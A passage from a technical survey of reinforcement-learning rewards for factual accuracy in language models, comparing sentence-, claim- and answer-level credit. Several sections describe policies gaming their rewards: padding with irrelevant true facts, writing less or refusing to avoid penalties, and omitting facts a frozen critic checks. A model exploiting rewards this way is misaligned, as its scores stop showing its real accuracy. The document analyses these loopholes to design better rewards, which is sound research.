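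The complete method uses three rounds, each with newly sampled answers, and reached an F1 score of 86.5. Precision rose only 2.2 points, to 79.6, while the average number of claims doubled from 67 to 135, so most of the F1 gain came from longer answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) later found that FactAlign's published model improved on its base model, but a retrained version did not.

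### Rewarding steps of reasoning

Other methods check the reasoning a model writes before a short final answer. The usual reward depends only on whether that answer is correct, so a model can earn the full reward for a correct guess based on invented facts. Questions that require several documents suit this research because each comes with the relevant passages, which a verifier can compare with every reasoning step.

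*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) presents FSPO, a method that adjusts the training signal for individual sentences. A small verification model labels each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. FSPO adds the average of these labels to the reward for a correct final answer, and GRPO uses the total to compute one advantage for the whole text. FSPO then reverses the sign of this advantage for contradicted sentences in texts that scored above average and for supported sentences in texts that scored below average. All other sentences keep the shared advantage.

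Training with FSPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, a test of choosing between a correct and a false answer, and from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA. But this was a base model with no instruction training, and 8,000 of the 10,000 training problems were mathematics problems, so these gains include much more than the effect of rewarding sentences separately. A fairer baseline received the same sentence verdicts as part of a single reward. Throughout training, FSPO scored higher than this baseline on HaluEval-QA and on a mathematics test, which suggests that applying each verdict to its own sentence helped.

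FSPO encourages any supported sentence, even an irrelevant one. A model could therefore improve its training signal by padding its reasoning with true statements from the passages. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, raise this objection and check something narrower, which is whether a step relies only on the evidence that the question requires. They also weaken updates instead of reversing them. If an answer has an advantage of +1 or −1, the three approaches treat its steps as follows, where α is a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

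| Method | Bad step in a good answer | Good step in a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | +1 | −1 |
| FSPO | −1 | +1 |
| FaithRL | +α | −α |

With α at zero, a bad step in a good answer has no effect on training, so FaithRL doesn't suppress such steps. But it also does less damage than FSPO if the verifier is wrong.

FaithRL changes the reward for the final answer too. If the model initially answers correctly at a rate x₀ and hallucinates at a rate y₀, the reward is y₀ for a correct answer, −x₀ for a hallucinated one, and zero for declining an answerable question. For a model that starts with 40% correct and 50% hallucinated answers, answering has a positive expected reward only if its chance of being right exceeds 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or 44%. Compared with earlier reinforcement learning methods, FaithRL lowered hallucination by an average of 4.7 percentage points and raised correctness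 by 1.6. These averages measure the combined effect of the new answer reward and the step credit.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a different method, also called FaithRL, for small reasoning models. It combines rewards for individual steps with comparisons between continuations that share the same beginning.

### Giving each claim its own advantage

In their pilot test, Xie and colleagues found true and false claims mixed within single reasoning steps as well as whole texts, so even sentence-level credit can reward a false claim or penalize a true one. Their method, FARCA, gives each claim its own advantage.

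GPT-4o first extracts the claims from the reasoning and returns the words that express each one. Rules then correct common mistakes, such as matching a claim to an earlier mention of the same name. During training, this procedure located about 98.3% of the claims. A verifier next gives each claim a support score h between 0 and 1, which FARCA converts to a scale from −1 to +1:

r = 2h − 1

The verifier can be wrong, so FARCA also estimates how far to trust each verdict. It removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. If the score changes a lot, the verdict depended on relevant evidence. If it barely changes, the verifier may have relied on wording or on general associations. With Δ as the size of the change in r, the weight on the verdict is:

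w = sigmoid((Δ − 0.16) / 0.2)

The value 0.16 is the median change in a sample of the training data. Xie and colleagues checked three verifiers against human labels and found that, for all three, verdicts that depended more on the evidence were more often correct.

FARCA then blends the shared advantage A with the verdict on the claim:

advantage of the claim = (1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

Tokens that belong to several claims receive the average of those claims' advantages, and tokens outside any claim keep the shared one.

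Suppose a text with an advantage of +1 contains the claim that Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921. The verifier gives the claim a support score of 0.1, so r is −0.8. Removing the sentence with the correct year raises the score to a neutral 0.5, which changes r by 0.8. The weight is therefore 0.96 and the claim's advantage is −0.73, so training suppresses the claim while reinforcing the rest of the text. If removing the sentence had changed r by only 0.02, the weight would have been 0.33 and the advantage +0.40, so training would have reinforced the claim, but less than the text around it.

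This test handles invented claims poorly. If the evidence does not mention a claim's subject, removing a sentence changes nothing, and w falls to 0.31. Even with the lowest possible support score, the claim's advantage in a good answer would be 0.69 − 0.31, or +0.38, so the formula would still reinforce it. The test can also give too little weight to a true claim that two passages support, because removing one leaves the other.

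FARCA reversed the direction of the update for 10.7% of the claims' text spans. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The first column of figures gives the average score on four hallucination tests, and the second gives the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Training | Hallucination tests (higher is better) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.94 | 32.20 |
| GRPO without factual rewards | 23.21 | 53.22 |
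| FSPO | 20.04 | 36.20 |
| FaithRL (Gui and colleagues) | 23.61 | 53.80 |
| FARCA, credit spread over each sentence | 24.40 | 61.00 |
| FARCA, all verdicts trusted equally | 24.43 | 61.40 |
| FARCA | 25.36 | 63.20 |

The version that spreads credit over each sentence uses the same claims, verdicts and weights as the full method and differs only in which tokens receive the credit. This makes it the most direct available comparison between sentences and claims, and claim-level credit scored 0.96 points higher. Treating all verdicts as equally reliable lowered the score by almost as much. Xie and colleagues do not give a margin of error, but varying the constant 0.2 in the formula for w between 0.1 and 0.3 changed the average by no more than 0.16 points, so the benefit of claim-level credit is probably more than random variation between runs.

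The other gaps in the table warrant caution. FSPO did worse here than GRPO without any factual rewards, although it had beaten GRPO in Li and Ng's own experiments. Absolute scores are also very low. FARCA's model scored 3.56 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and 26.67 on HaluEval-QA. In Li and Ng's version of HaluEval-QA, the model chooses between two answers, so guessing would score 50%. If Xie and colleagues used the same format, the lower score suggests that many responses failed for reasons unrelated to factual knowledge, such as not making a clear choice.

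The mathematics results are harder still to explain. FARCA applies factual credit only to questions that come with evidence and trains on mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO, but it scored 10 points higher on MATH-500 than GRPO trained on the same data. Its gain on the hallucination tests was only 2.1 points. Spreading the credit over sentences preserved almost 8 of the 10 points, so most of the mathematics gain did not depend on locating claims. Better habits learned from the factual questions may have carried over to mathematics, or the runs may have differed in some other way, which could also have contributed to the gain in factuality.

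### Checking claims without rewarding them separately

An experiment on image captions took the opposite approach, and improved the checks without reducing the unit of reward. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text. Gemini 3 Pro compared each caption with a reference caption, listed the differences and checked each one against the image. A formula then turned the errors into a single reward for the caption. In its simpler version:

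reward = 1 − (weighted errors in the caption) / (largest weight × number of differences)

GRPO applied the reward from the detailed checks to every token in the caption, so a correct color and an incorrect count received the same advantage. In the baseline, Gemini rated the whole caption from 0 to 10. Both runs used the same training images, starting model and training procedure, so comparing them shows the effect of detailed checks without claim-level credit.

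The policies trained on overall ratings quickly learned to hallucinate less, but they did so partly by writing shorter captions that left out more facts. A public captioning benchmark gives the following average F1 scores:

| Reward | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 69.5 |
| Overall rating, without a reference caption | 65.8 |
| Overall rating, with a reference caption | 67.9 |
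| Errors in the caption only | 69.3 |
| Errors compared with those in the reference | 71.5 |

The best claim-based reward beat the overall rating by 3.6 points when both used a reference caption, a gain comparable to those from rewarding smaller units in FoRAG and RLFH. A reward that counted only the caption's own errors barely changed the score, but one that also credited the caption for avoiding the reference's errors raised it.

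Scoring errors separately also let the researchers choose how cautious the captions should be, even though the policy received only a single combined reward. With equal weights for minor and severe errors, captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts. A heavy penalty on severe errors reduced hallucinations to 1.32 but increased missing facts to 0.92.

Gemini wrote the reference captions, supplied the rewards and counted the hallucinations and missing facts, so the captions may partly reflect its preferences. Three human experts agreed with 87% of its judgments on about 300 claims. Its counts of missing facts correlated only weakly with GPT-5.2's (0.33, compared with 0.54 for hallucinations).

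### How much of the gain comes from the unit?

The table collects the comparisons that come closest to changing only the unit.

| Experiment | Change of unit | Gain in percentage points | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoRAG (Cai and colleagues) | answer to sentence | 5.0 and 2.9 | labels for the reward model |
| RLFH (Wen and colleagues) | answer to claim | 1.7 and 3.9 | none intended |
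| FARCA (Xie and colleagues) | sentence to claim | 1.0 | none intended |

The rows use different measures, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. But in each case, rewarding smaller units added between one and five points. In RLFH, one reward per answer produced 43% of the full improvement for Qwen and 17% for Llama, and the rest came from smaller units. In FoRAG, one reward per answer produced more than half of the improvement. The share of the improvement that comes from smaller units therefore varies widely between methods and models. Better verdicts and a different balance between precision and detail can have effects as large as those of smaller units.

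These three experiments used policies with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models might benefit less from separate rewards if each answer contains fewer errors to separate from the correct claims. They might also benefit more, because their answers can be longer and a single score would then cover more claims. None of the three experiments tested either possibility directly.

It is also unclear whether smaller units lead to a better policy or only to faster learning. If the main problem with a shared score is noise, more samples should narrow the gap. The toxicity experiment fits this explanation, since the policy with sentence rewards improved in fewer steps. FoRAG and RLFH report only one final result for each unit, so their results don't show whether the answer-level policies would have caught up. More samples would require extra computation, but smaller units also add work,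 because every sentence or claim needs a verdict and each verdict must be reliably matched to the text.

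## Can a single score work if it is computed from checked facts?

A pipeline can check an answer claim by claim and still return one score for the whole text. The policy still learns from a noisy, shared score, but that score depends on evidence rather than an annotator's overall impression. ClaimDiff-RL used this approach on image captions and outperformed an overall rating. For long written answers, the results depend heavily on the formula that turns the verdicts into a score. The formula has to weigh detail against errors and assign a value to refusing to answer, and training tends to expose its loopholes.

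### Ranked pairs and learned judges

The earliest of these methods used claim checks to build training pairs. FactTune (Tian et al., 2023) samples several answers to a prompt, scores them with FActScore and uses DPO to make the model more likely to produce the more precise ones. FLAME (Lin et al., 2024) is designed for a mixture of prompts, which it first sorts by whether they ask for facts, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* explains. On factual prompts, it fine-tunes the model on the model's own answers, because text from elsewhere may contain facts the model never learned, and training on those can teach it to make things up. To build DPO pairs, FLAME then ranks answers by factual precision on factual prompts and by how well they follow the instruction on the others.

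Both methods collect their pairs once, so the pairs gradually stop resembling what the policy writes. Reinforcement learning on fresh answers avoids this, but it needs a score for every new answer. A reward model trained to predict factual correctness can supply these scores with little effort, although it has gaps in its knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed how such gaps affect its scores. They trained Llama 2 7B to judge whether answers to quiz questions were correct. Half of the training answers to familiar questions were correct. For unfamiliar questions, one version of the model saw only correct answers and another saw only wrong ones. On unfamiliar test questions, the first version tended to score every answer as correct, and the second tended to score every answer as wrong.

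In reinforcement learning, scores that were too high did more harm than scores that were too low, presumably because training then reinforces invented claims. Kang and colleagues therefore built "conservative" reward models, which avoid giving high scores to unfamiliar material. Policies trained with these models wrote accurate biographies and plot summaries more reliably than policies trained with standard ones.

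### A formula for precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, checks each new answer during training. Its reward is the sum of F / (T + 1) for precision, λ log(1 + F) for detail, and μ if an LLM judge prefers the answer to a reference answer. As before, F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. The second term is needed because a policy rewarded only for precision can state one safe fact and stop. The judge is meant to catch answers that gain detail by adding correct but irrelevant facts. For example, when asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of the model described him as an immigration attorney, admitted that it had few details, and continued with a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

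The three invented answers from the discussion of Bradley-Terry scores show how the first two terms trade off:

| Answer | Supported claims (F) | All claims (T) | F / (T + 1) | log(1 + F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 0.818 | 2.303 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0.857 | 1.946 |
| C | 12 | 15 | 0.750 | 2.565 |

Without the logarithm, the error-free answer B leads A by 0.039. A's logarithm is larger by 0.357, so A overtakes B once λ exceeds 0.039 / 0.357, or about 0.11. C overtakes B when λ is about 0.17 and A when it is about 0.26. The Meta researchers tested no λ above 0.1, and their main model used zero, so B scored higher on the factual terms at every value they used. But they set μ to 0.1, which is more than twice B's lead. A would therefore win if the LLM judge found A better than the reference answer and did not find B better. In close cases like this one, the judge's opinion of the whole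 answer decides which answer gets the higher reward.

Checking had to become much faster before it could run during training, because the original VeriScore pipeline needed about two minutes per answer. Sending all the extraction and verification requests in parallel and running the web searches at the same time cut this to less than five seconds. The checking models alone occupied 32 high-end GPUs, as many as were used to update the policy.

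The policy was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, first fine-tuned on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each prompt. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred an answer over the original model's.

| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| DPO on pairs ranked by precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
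| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main model, trained for precision and relevance, gained 23.1 points of precision and wrote 23% more supported claims. A later reproduction of this method, with a tenth of the training, did not match those gains. DPO came within 0.3 points of the main model's precision, so the new reward's advantage is mostly in answer quality. Much of that advantage comes from the relevance term, since GRPO without it also lost to the original model.

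The policy with the highest precision in the table also has the lowest win rate. It learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. A developer who looked only at precision would have picked it.

The logarithm was meant to stop a policy from raising its score by writing less, but the precision-only policy did not write less even without it. One reason may be the extra 1 in the first term's denominator. An answer with one correct claim scores 0.5, while one with 30 correct claims scores 0.97. As *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out, the first term therefore favors longer answers at the same precision even when λ is zero.

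### All or nothing

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) removed partial credit. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) gives an answer 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" scores 1. If the documents cover every false claim, B scores 1 while A and C score 0.

The verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against eight retrieved passages instead of splitting it into claims, which makes it two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward. The passages come from web pages collected for each prompt before training. VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported when the search neither confirms nor contradicts it. Binary RAR looks for contradictions, so it lets such claims pass. This avoids penalizing a true claim for a failed search, but it can also reward a made-up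 claim that no document mentions.

The effect of this reward depends on the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. If β is the strength of the penalty and π₀ is the reference model, the policy that maximizes the reward minus the penalty is:

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × e^(reward / β)

Every answer that passes has the same reward, so the ideal policy multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. If a polished answer and a plain one both pass, their relative probabilities stay the same. A continuous score would shift probability toward whichever one scored slightly higher.

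Length still matters, because a long answer has more chances to fail. If each claim has a 10% risk of contradicting the evidence, an answer with five claims passes 59% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 4% of the time. Training therefore favors shorter answers and refusals, and only the penalty for drifting counteracts this. In one test, Chen and colleagues set β, the weight of that penalty, to 0.001, and the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Tripling β prevented this.

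The table compares rewards on Qwen3-8B. The first column of numbers is the average share of unsupported claims in long answers on two tests. The second is the share of wrong answers to short questions, which the model could decline to answer. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers on general prompts.

| Training | Unsupported claims | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
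| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, LLM judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The LLM judge rated overall quality from 0 to 10, and training on its ratings made long answers less accurate. In one published example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1. The two evidence-based rewards reduced unsupported claims by similar amounts in long answers. They differed much more on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore policy lost 12.5 points by replacing specifics with safe generalities.

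Binary RAR also shortened answers, but mostly by removing errors. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions about entities of varying fame, the policy declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Its correct answers only dropped from about 20% of all questions to 18%, so most refusals replaced answers that would have been wrong. When prompted to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before training.

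The AlpacaEval result is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues stopped training when any of ten general benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, fell by more than 10%, and then used the same benchmarks to show that the policy had kept its general abilities. *Only Say What You Know* later compared the two rewards by training four models with each, and reported average VeriScore results within 0.7 points of each other.

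### Does the yes-or-no scale explain the result?

Binary RAR differs from a VeriScore reward in its scale, the unit the verifier checks and the kind of error it looks for. Chen and colleagues tried three intermediate versions.

| Reward | Scale | Unit checked | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | continuous | claim | support |
| Binary VeriScore | yes or no, with a cutoff at 0.5 | claim | support |
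| Conflict-only VeriScore | continuous | claim | no contradiction |
| Rating-based RAR | 0 to 10 | whole answer | factuality rating |
| Binary RAR | yes or no | whole answer | no contradiction |

All three intermediate versions balanced accuracy and general quality less well than Binary RAR. Binary VeriScore remained sensitive to writing style. The conflict-only version encouraged correct but barely relevant statements, and the rating-based version encouraged styles that the verifier happened to score highly. A yes-or-no scale, a whole-answer check and a search for contradictions were therefore each insufficient alone.

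The comparison leaves out an important option, which is to check each claim separately and give a reward of 1 only if none contradicts the evidence. Binary VeriScore is much more lenient, because an answer can pass with half of its claims unsupported. Its poor results could be due to this low cutoff, so they may not apply to yes-or-no rewards in general.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter score in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They split each long answer into claims and gave the answer a 1 only if the evidence supported all of them. They subtracted up to 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text and up to another 0.2 for a lack of detail. When they replaced the yes-or-no part with the share of supported claims, claim accuracy was slightly higher and the accuracy of whole answers changed little.

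But strictness had a clear drawback. The table shows Qwen3-4B before and after training. Multiplying the number of claims by their accuracy gives the number of accurate claims per answer.

| Test | Claims per answer | Accuracy of claims | Accurate claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers based on a given document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
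| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

On biographies, where most of the original claims were false, the policy became far more accurate and gave more correct information per prompt, even though it declined about 30% of the questions. On the other two tests, the original answers were already 84–90% accurate, and the policy dropped 30–45% of its correct claims to remove the remaining errors. Binary RAR kept nearly all the correct claims in its biographies, but that test also started from mostly false answers. Wang and colleagues trained without a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which may have made it easier for the policy to shorten its answers.

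They tried two other ways to restore detail. The first rewarded answers that a judge rated more informative than the original model's. It did not increase the number of claims, possibly because the judge rated the longer original answers lower for their errors. The second rewarded the number of claims directly. It produced longer answers, but also the lowest accuracy of the options compared.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present evidence for a finer scale in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained two small models on medical and scientific questions, with a list of criteria for each question. A judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10, and the reward was the weighted average. Ratings led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, and at least that many would occur by chance about 23% of the time if the comparisons were independent.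 Ratings did better in seven of the eight comparisons with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, and in three of the eight with the weaker one.

Ratings probably help because they produce fewer ties, which provide no training signal for GRPO. They produced fewer tied pairs than true-or-false verdicts in all eight training setups. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than the verdicts but still tended to train better policies.

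This experiment doesn't directly contradict Binary RAR. An average of many true-or-false verdicts can take many values, but Binary RAR gives the whole answer one of only two, so ties are a greater danger. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to verify claims, proves that learning signals collapse under a yes-or-no reward when an output has several required parts and the model can't reliably get them all right. Suppose an answer has 30 claims, each with a 5% risk of contradicting the evidence. About 21% of answers pass, and 14% of groups of eight contain no passing answer. If the risk is 15%, fewer than 1% of answers pass, and 94% of groups contain none.

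Finer scales have a different weakness when the algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO usually does. If seven answers receive a 7 and one receives an 8 because of its style, the last one's advantage is 2.65. A yes-or-no reward gives the same advantage to the only correct answer in a group of eight. A slight preference for a style can therefore affect training as much as the difference between a false answer and a true one. This may be why the rating-based version of RAR did poorly. Which scale is better probably depends on whether small differences in a judge's ratings reflect real differences in quality, which would also fit the results for Zhang and colleagues' two judges.

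### What should a refusal earn?

A score based on checked facts also has to say what happens when the model declines to answer. For a short question, this comes down to three numbers, the rewards for a correct answer, a refusal and a wrong answer. Answering has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right is above:

(refusal − wrong) / (correct − wrong)

| Reward | Correct | Refusal | Wrong | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
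|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, first version | 2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
| Kang and colleagues, second version | 2 | 0 | −3 | 60% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

Kang and colleagues tested their two versions on four-option multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess is right 25% of the time. As questions became less familiar, the policy trained with the first reward guessed more often, while the one trained with the second declined to answer more often. The last row again shows how much Binary RAR depends on the penalty for drifting, because its reward never favors an uncertain answer over a refusal.

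KnowRL combines such a scheme with a check on the model's reasoning. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, add three parts:

reward = format (1 or −1) + final answer (2, 1 or −1) + share of supported facts in the reasoning (0 to 1)

GPT-4o mini extracts the facts from the reasoning and compares them with passages from a knowledge base. GRPO then uses the total reward as a single score. A refusal after fully supported reasoning earns as much as a correct answer after entirely invented reasoning, so the factual part of the score can offset the reward for a lucky guess. FARCA's basic reward is a similar sum, but Xie and colleagues weight each fact by how reliable its verdict is.

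Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On 300 SimpleQA questions, its wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, while correct answers stayed at about 1.7%. The model had learned to refuse more often but not to answer more questions correctly. This is still useful on a test where the model is nearly always wrong, and with a threshold of 67%, it would have earned more reward by refusing even more often.

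A much smaller reward for refusing can also work. Wang and colleagues used a reward of 0.1, which was enough to cut Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 65.9% to 28.9%, while correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. The model was trained on other TriviaQA questions, which probably helped. On SimpleQA, correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. In the Xiaomi model's training, wrong answers dropped within about 40 steps, and correct answers increased substantially only after that, so refusing seems to be much easier to learn than answering correctly.

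A policy can learn to decline unanswerable questions only when the prompt tells it to. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues told the model in half of the training prompts to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model never declined an unanswerable question. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt.

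Extending the check to every claim in the model's reasoning was expensive. It improved answers based on a given document but made LongFact answers less accurate, possibly because the checker counts a tentative idea as a false claim even when the model corrects it a few lines later. Having the model summarize its reasoning and checking only the summary gave more balanced results.

### Rewarding what an answer leaves out

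Precision depends only on the claims that an answer contains. To reward completeness, a formula needs some idea of what the answer should have included. VeriScore uses a target number of claims, which any true claims can fill. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, use a list of specific facts instead. Their method, KLCF, was developed at Baidu and does most of its checking before training:

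1. The base model answers each prompt.
2. A verifier checks the claims in those answers against Wikipedia.
3. The supported claims, without duplicates and trivial ones, become a checklist for the prompt.
4. A second model learns from the supported and refuted claims to estimate the probability that a claim is true.

The factual part of the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = a × recall + b × precision + c × truthfulness

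Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. Precision here is the same share, but counted only among the checklist facts that the answer either states or contradicts. Truthfulness is the average estimated probability that the answer's claims are true. Suppose the checklist for Marie Curie has six facts, and an answer states three of them correctly, gets the year of the chemistry prize wrong and omits two. Its recall is 0.5 and its precision is 0.75. If the answer also invented a third Nobel Prize that contradicts nothing on the checklist, only the truthfulness model could lower its score.

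Li and colleagues varied the weights on Qwen2.5-14B. The first column of figures is factual precision on FActScore's biographies. The next two come from LongWiki, a set of prompts based on Wikipedia articles.

| Weights on recall, precision and truthfulness | Biography precision | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 66.1% | 43.5% |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 67.8% | 42.4% |
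| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 68.1% | 55.2% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 69.5% | 43.4% | 67.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 36.9% | 72.4% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone made the policy very precise, but it lost nearly half of its recall. Rewarding the checklist alone changed little on these tests. Combining the two (middle row) raised precision by 12 to 14 points and recall slightly. A policy can therefore improve in both precision and recall with one score per answer, provided that the score includes both.

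A second comparison started from a model already fine-tuned on reasoning examples. On LongFact, GRPO with a FActScore reward reached 78.0% precision and 40.6% recall, while KLCF reached 78.3% precision and 66.8% recall. KLCF needs no searches during training and takes about 2 seconds per answer, compared with 11 seconds for a parallel version of VeriScore.

During training, the truthfulness model judges claims without evidence, so it has the same weakness that Kang and colleagues found in reward models. Its training data contain two supported claims for each refuted one. If the ratio is similar among claims that the model cannot judge, it may lean toward "true" on unfamiliar claims, which is the more harmful mistake. The checklist also includes only facts that the base model had already written, so KLCF is better suited to helping a model use what it already knows than to teaching it new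 facts.

Other checklists come from retrieved sources. In *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) reward answers for including key facts that their method cross-checks between sources. They report better recall and closer agreement with the sources.

These experiments use policies with at most 32 billion parameters and do not show which rewards Meta, Baidu and Xiaomi use for their language model products.

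### Checking only the likeliest error

An answer is free of errors exactly when its weakest claim is true, so a method that could find that claim would need only one check to decide an all-or-nothing reward. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea. A second language model, the critic, reads the answer and names the fact most likely to be wrong, and an external checker tests that fact. If the fact is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0, and if it is true, the rewards are reversed. DPO then updates both models, so the critic keeps adapting as the policy's mistakes change.

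In the invented answer about Marie Curie, a good critic would pick the 1921 prize as the claim to check, and the answer would score zero after a single lookup. A poor critic might pick her birthplace instead, and the answer would get full marks despite its error. The reward's strictness therefore depends on how well the critic finds mistakes.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on biographies of 120 people and tested it on 50 others. They fixed the length at eight sentences so that the policy couldn't write less. ArmoRM is an ordinary reward model that scores the text without checking facts.

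| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Factual precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | none |
| FactTune, all facts checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC and FactTune reached similar precision, and FactTune's biographies contained slightly more correct facts, but RLAC made fewer than a fifth as many checks. The gap was smaller for four-sentence biographies, where FactTune made 4.4 times as many checks as RLAC instead of 5.7, because there were fewer facts to skip. ArmoRM's gain was about a third of FactTune's, which is some evidence that checking facts matters more than how many scores the policy receives.

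RLAC works only if the critic keeps learning. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic in a test on Qwen3-4B, precision was slightly higher than with the full method (0.825 against 0.817). But the biographies had only 17.8 correct facts, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with the full method. The policy had learned to leave out the kinds of facts that the frozen critic usually questioned. When the researchers replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones, precision fell to 0.607, below the 0.619 measured before training.

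## Do several scores, rubrics or written judgments keep more information?

Checking facts is slow and requires evidence, so many developers look for easier ways to improve judgments of whole answers. Some score several qualities separately or use a checklist, while others have a judge explain its verdict. These methods still give feedback on the whole answer, and most use no outside evidence.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

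A multi-score reward model is like an ordinary one, except that its head outputs several scores, such as one for correctness and another for verbosity. Training minimizes the squared difference between each predicted score and the rating the answer received. HelpSteer2, a common source of such ratings, has about 20,000 samples that people rated for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. UltraFeedback has 240,000, but GPT models rated them.

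A formula then combines the scores into one reward, most simply with fixed weights. ArmoRM, the reward model that RLAC outperformed on biographies, instead uses a small gating network to set the weights for each prompt, so correctness can count for more in a question about drug doses than in a request for a poem. The network learns these weights from about a million examples of which answer people or models preferred. If those preferences seldom depend on false claims, the network will learn to give correctness little weight, even if the correctness score itself is accurate.

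Ratings are scarcer than comparisons, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined the two. Their reward model has one shared body with two heads, a single-score head that learns from comparisons and a multi-score head that learns from ratings:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + Σₖ (predicted scoreₖ − ratingₖ)²

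The comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts. The table shows how well the average attribute score picked the better answer, using Mistral 7B. RewardBench is the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 ratings | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| HelpSteer2 ratings and 40,000 comparisons | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback ratings | 76.3% | 57.2% |
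| UltraFeedback ratings and 400,000 comparisons | 80.7% | 62.6% |

Adding HelpSteer2 ratings to 40,000 comparisons also raised the single score's accuracy on RewardBench, from 64.2% to 71.0% with Gemma 2B. In both cases the joint model saw more data than its baseline, so the gains reflect the extra labels as well as joint training. A 7-billion-parameter version with a gating network reached 89.0%, about the same as a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings (88.8%), but the smaller model was also trained on the additional comparisons.

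Zhang and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that joint training lowers the expected squared error of both heads when there is enough data. A second theorem states that an answer's average attribute score is at least a constant multiple of its single score, minus an error term. Both scores are weighted sums of the same bounded numbers, so some error term always makes this true, and the theorem is useful only if that term is small. Even then, a high single score doesn't guarantee good quality on each attribute, because the average can be high for an answer that is clear, helpful and wrong.

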